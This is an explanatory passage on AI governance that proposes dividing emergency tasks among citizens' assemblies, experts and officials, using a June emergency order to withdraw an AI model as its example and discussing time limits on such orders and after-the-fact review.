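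An advocate of citizens' assemblies proposed a division of tasks in August 2026 that gives assemblies the slow work and experts the urgent work. The table applies it to an emergency like the one officials believed they faced that June:

| Task | Who does it | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State values | Assembly | Months or years before | How much danger justifies withdrawing a model that millions of people use? |
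| Limit emergency powers | Assembly | Months or years before | How long can an order last without published reasons? |
| Diagnose the incident | Experts | Within hours or days | Does the technique defeat all the safeguards or only one? |
| Choose a response | Officials, within the limits | Within hours or days | Should the company withdraw the model or repair it? |
| Review what happened | Assembly | Months after | Did officials respect the limits, and were their reasons good enough? |

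Experts should diagnose incidents because they can start immediately, without first explaining a dangerous technique to a hundred residents. An assembly can still decide beforehand what officials may do with a diagnosis.

The June dispute raised both a factual question and a question of values. Testers could have quickly settled whether the technique worked on GPT-5.5. But officials and Anthropic could have had identical test results and still disagreed about whether a narrow weakness justifies withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. An assembly could have considered that second question a year earlier.

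Limits would also have made a practical difference. Suppose an assembly had recommended, and Congress had enacted, a rule that an emergency order lapses after 14 days unless officials publish their reasons or persuade a judge that secrecy is necessary. Officials could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but they would have had to explain themselves by 26 June, four days before they lifted the order.

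The limits would bind officials only if lawmakers enacted them, and an assembly might set them badly. A fourteen-day order could be too short if a company needs a month to repair a dangerous model. Lawmakers could let judges extend orders, but extensions might become routine. No one can foresee every emergency, so limits on time, secrecy and appeals will probably work better than a list of permitted actions.

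Reviewing an emergency afterwards may be the hardest task for an assembly, because the important evidence could still be secret. Members could rely on a summary from an inspector with security clearance, but they would be trusting someone the government had probably chosen. A congressional committee can demand the documents itself, so it may be better at reviewing the facts, leaving an assembly to judge whether the reasons were good enough.

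A government that wanted this arrangement would need to hold its first assembly before the next emergency and later ones at regular intervals. Even if assemblies met every year, the length of the tasks that AI can do would grow about tenfold between meetings. Members should therefore also name events that would trigger an early meeting, such as a second emergency order or a model passing a test they had expected models to keep failing.
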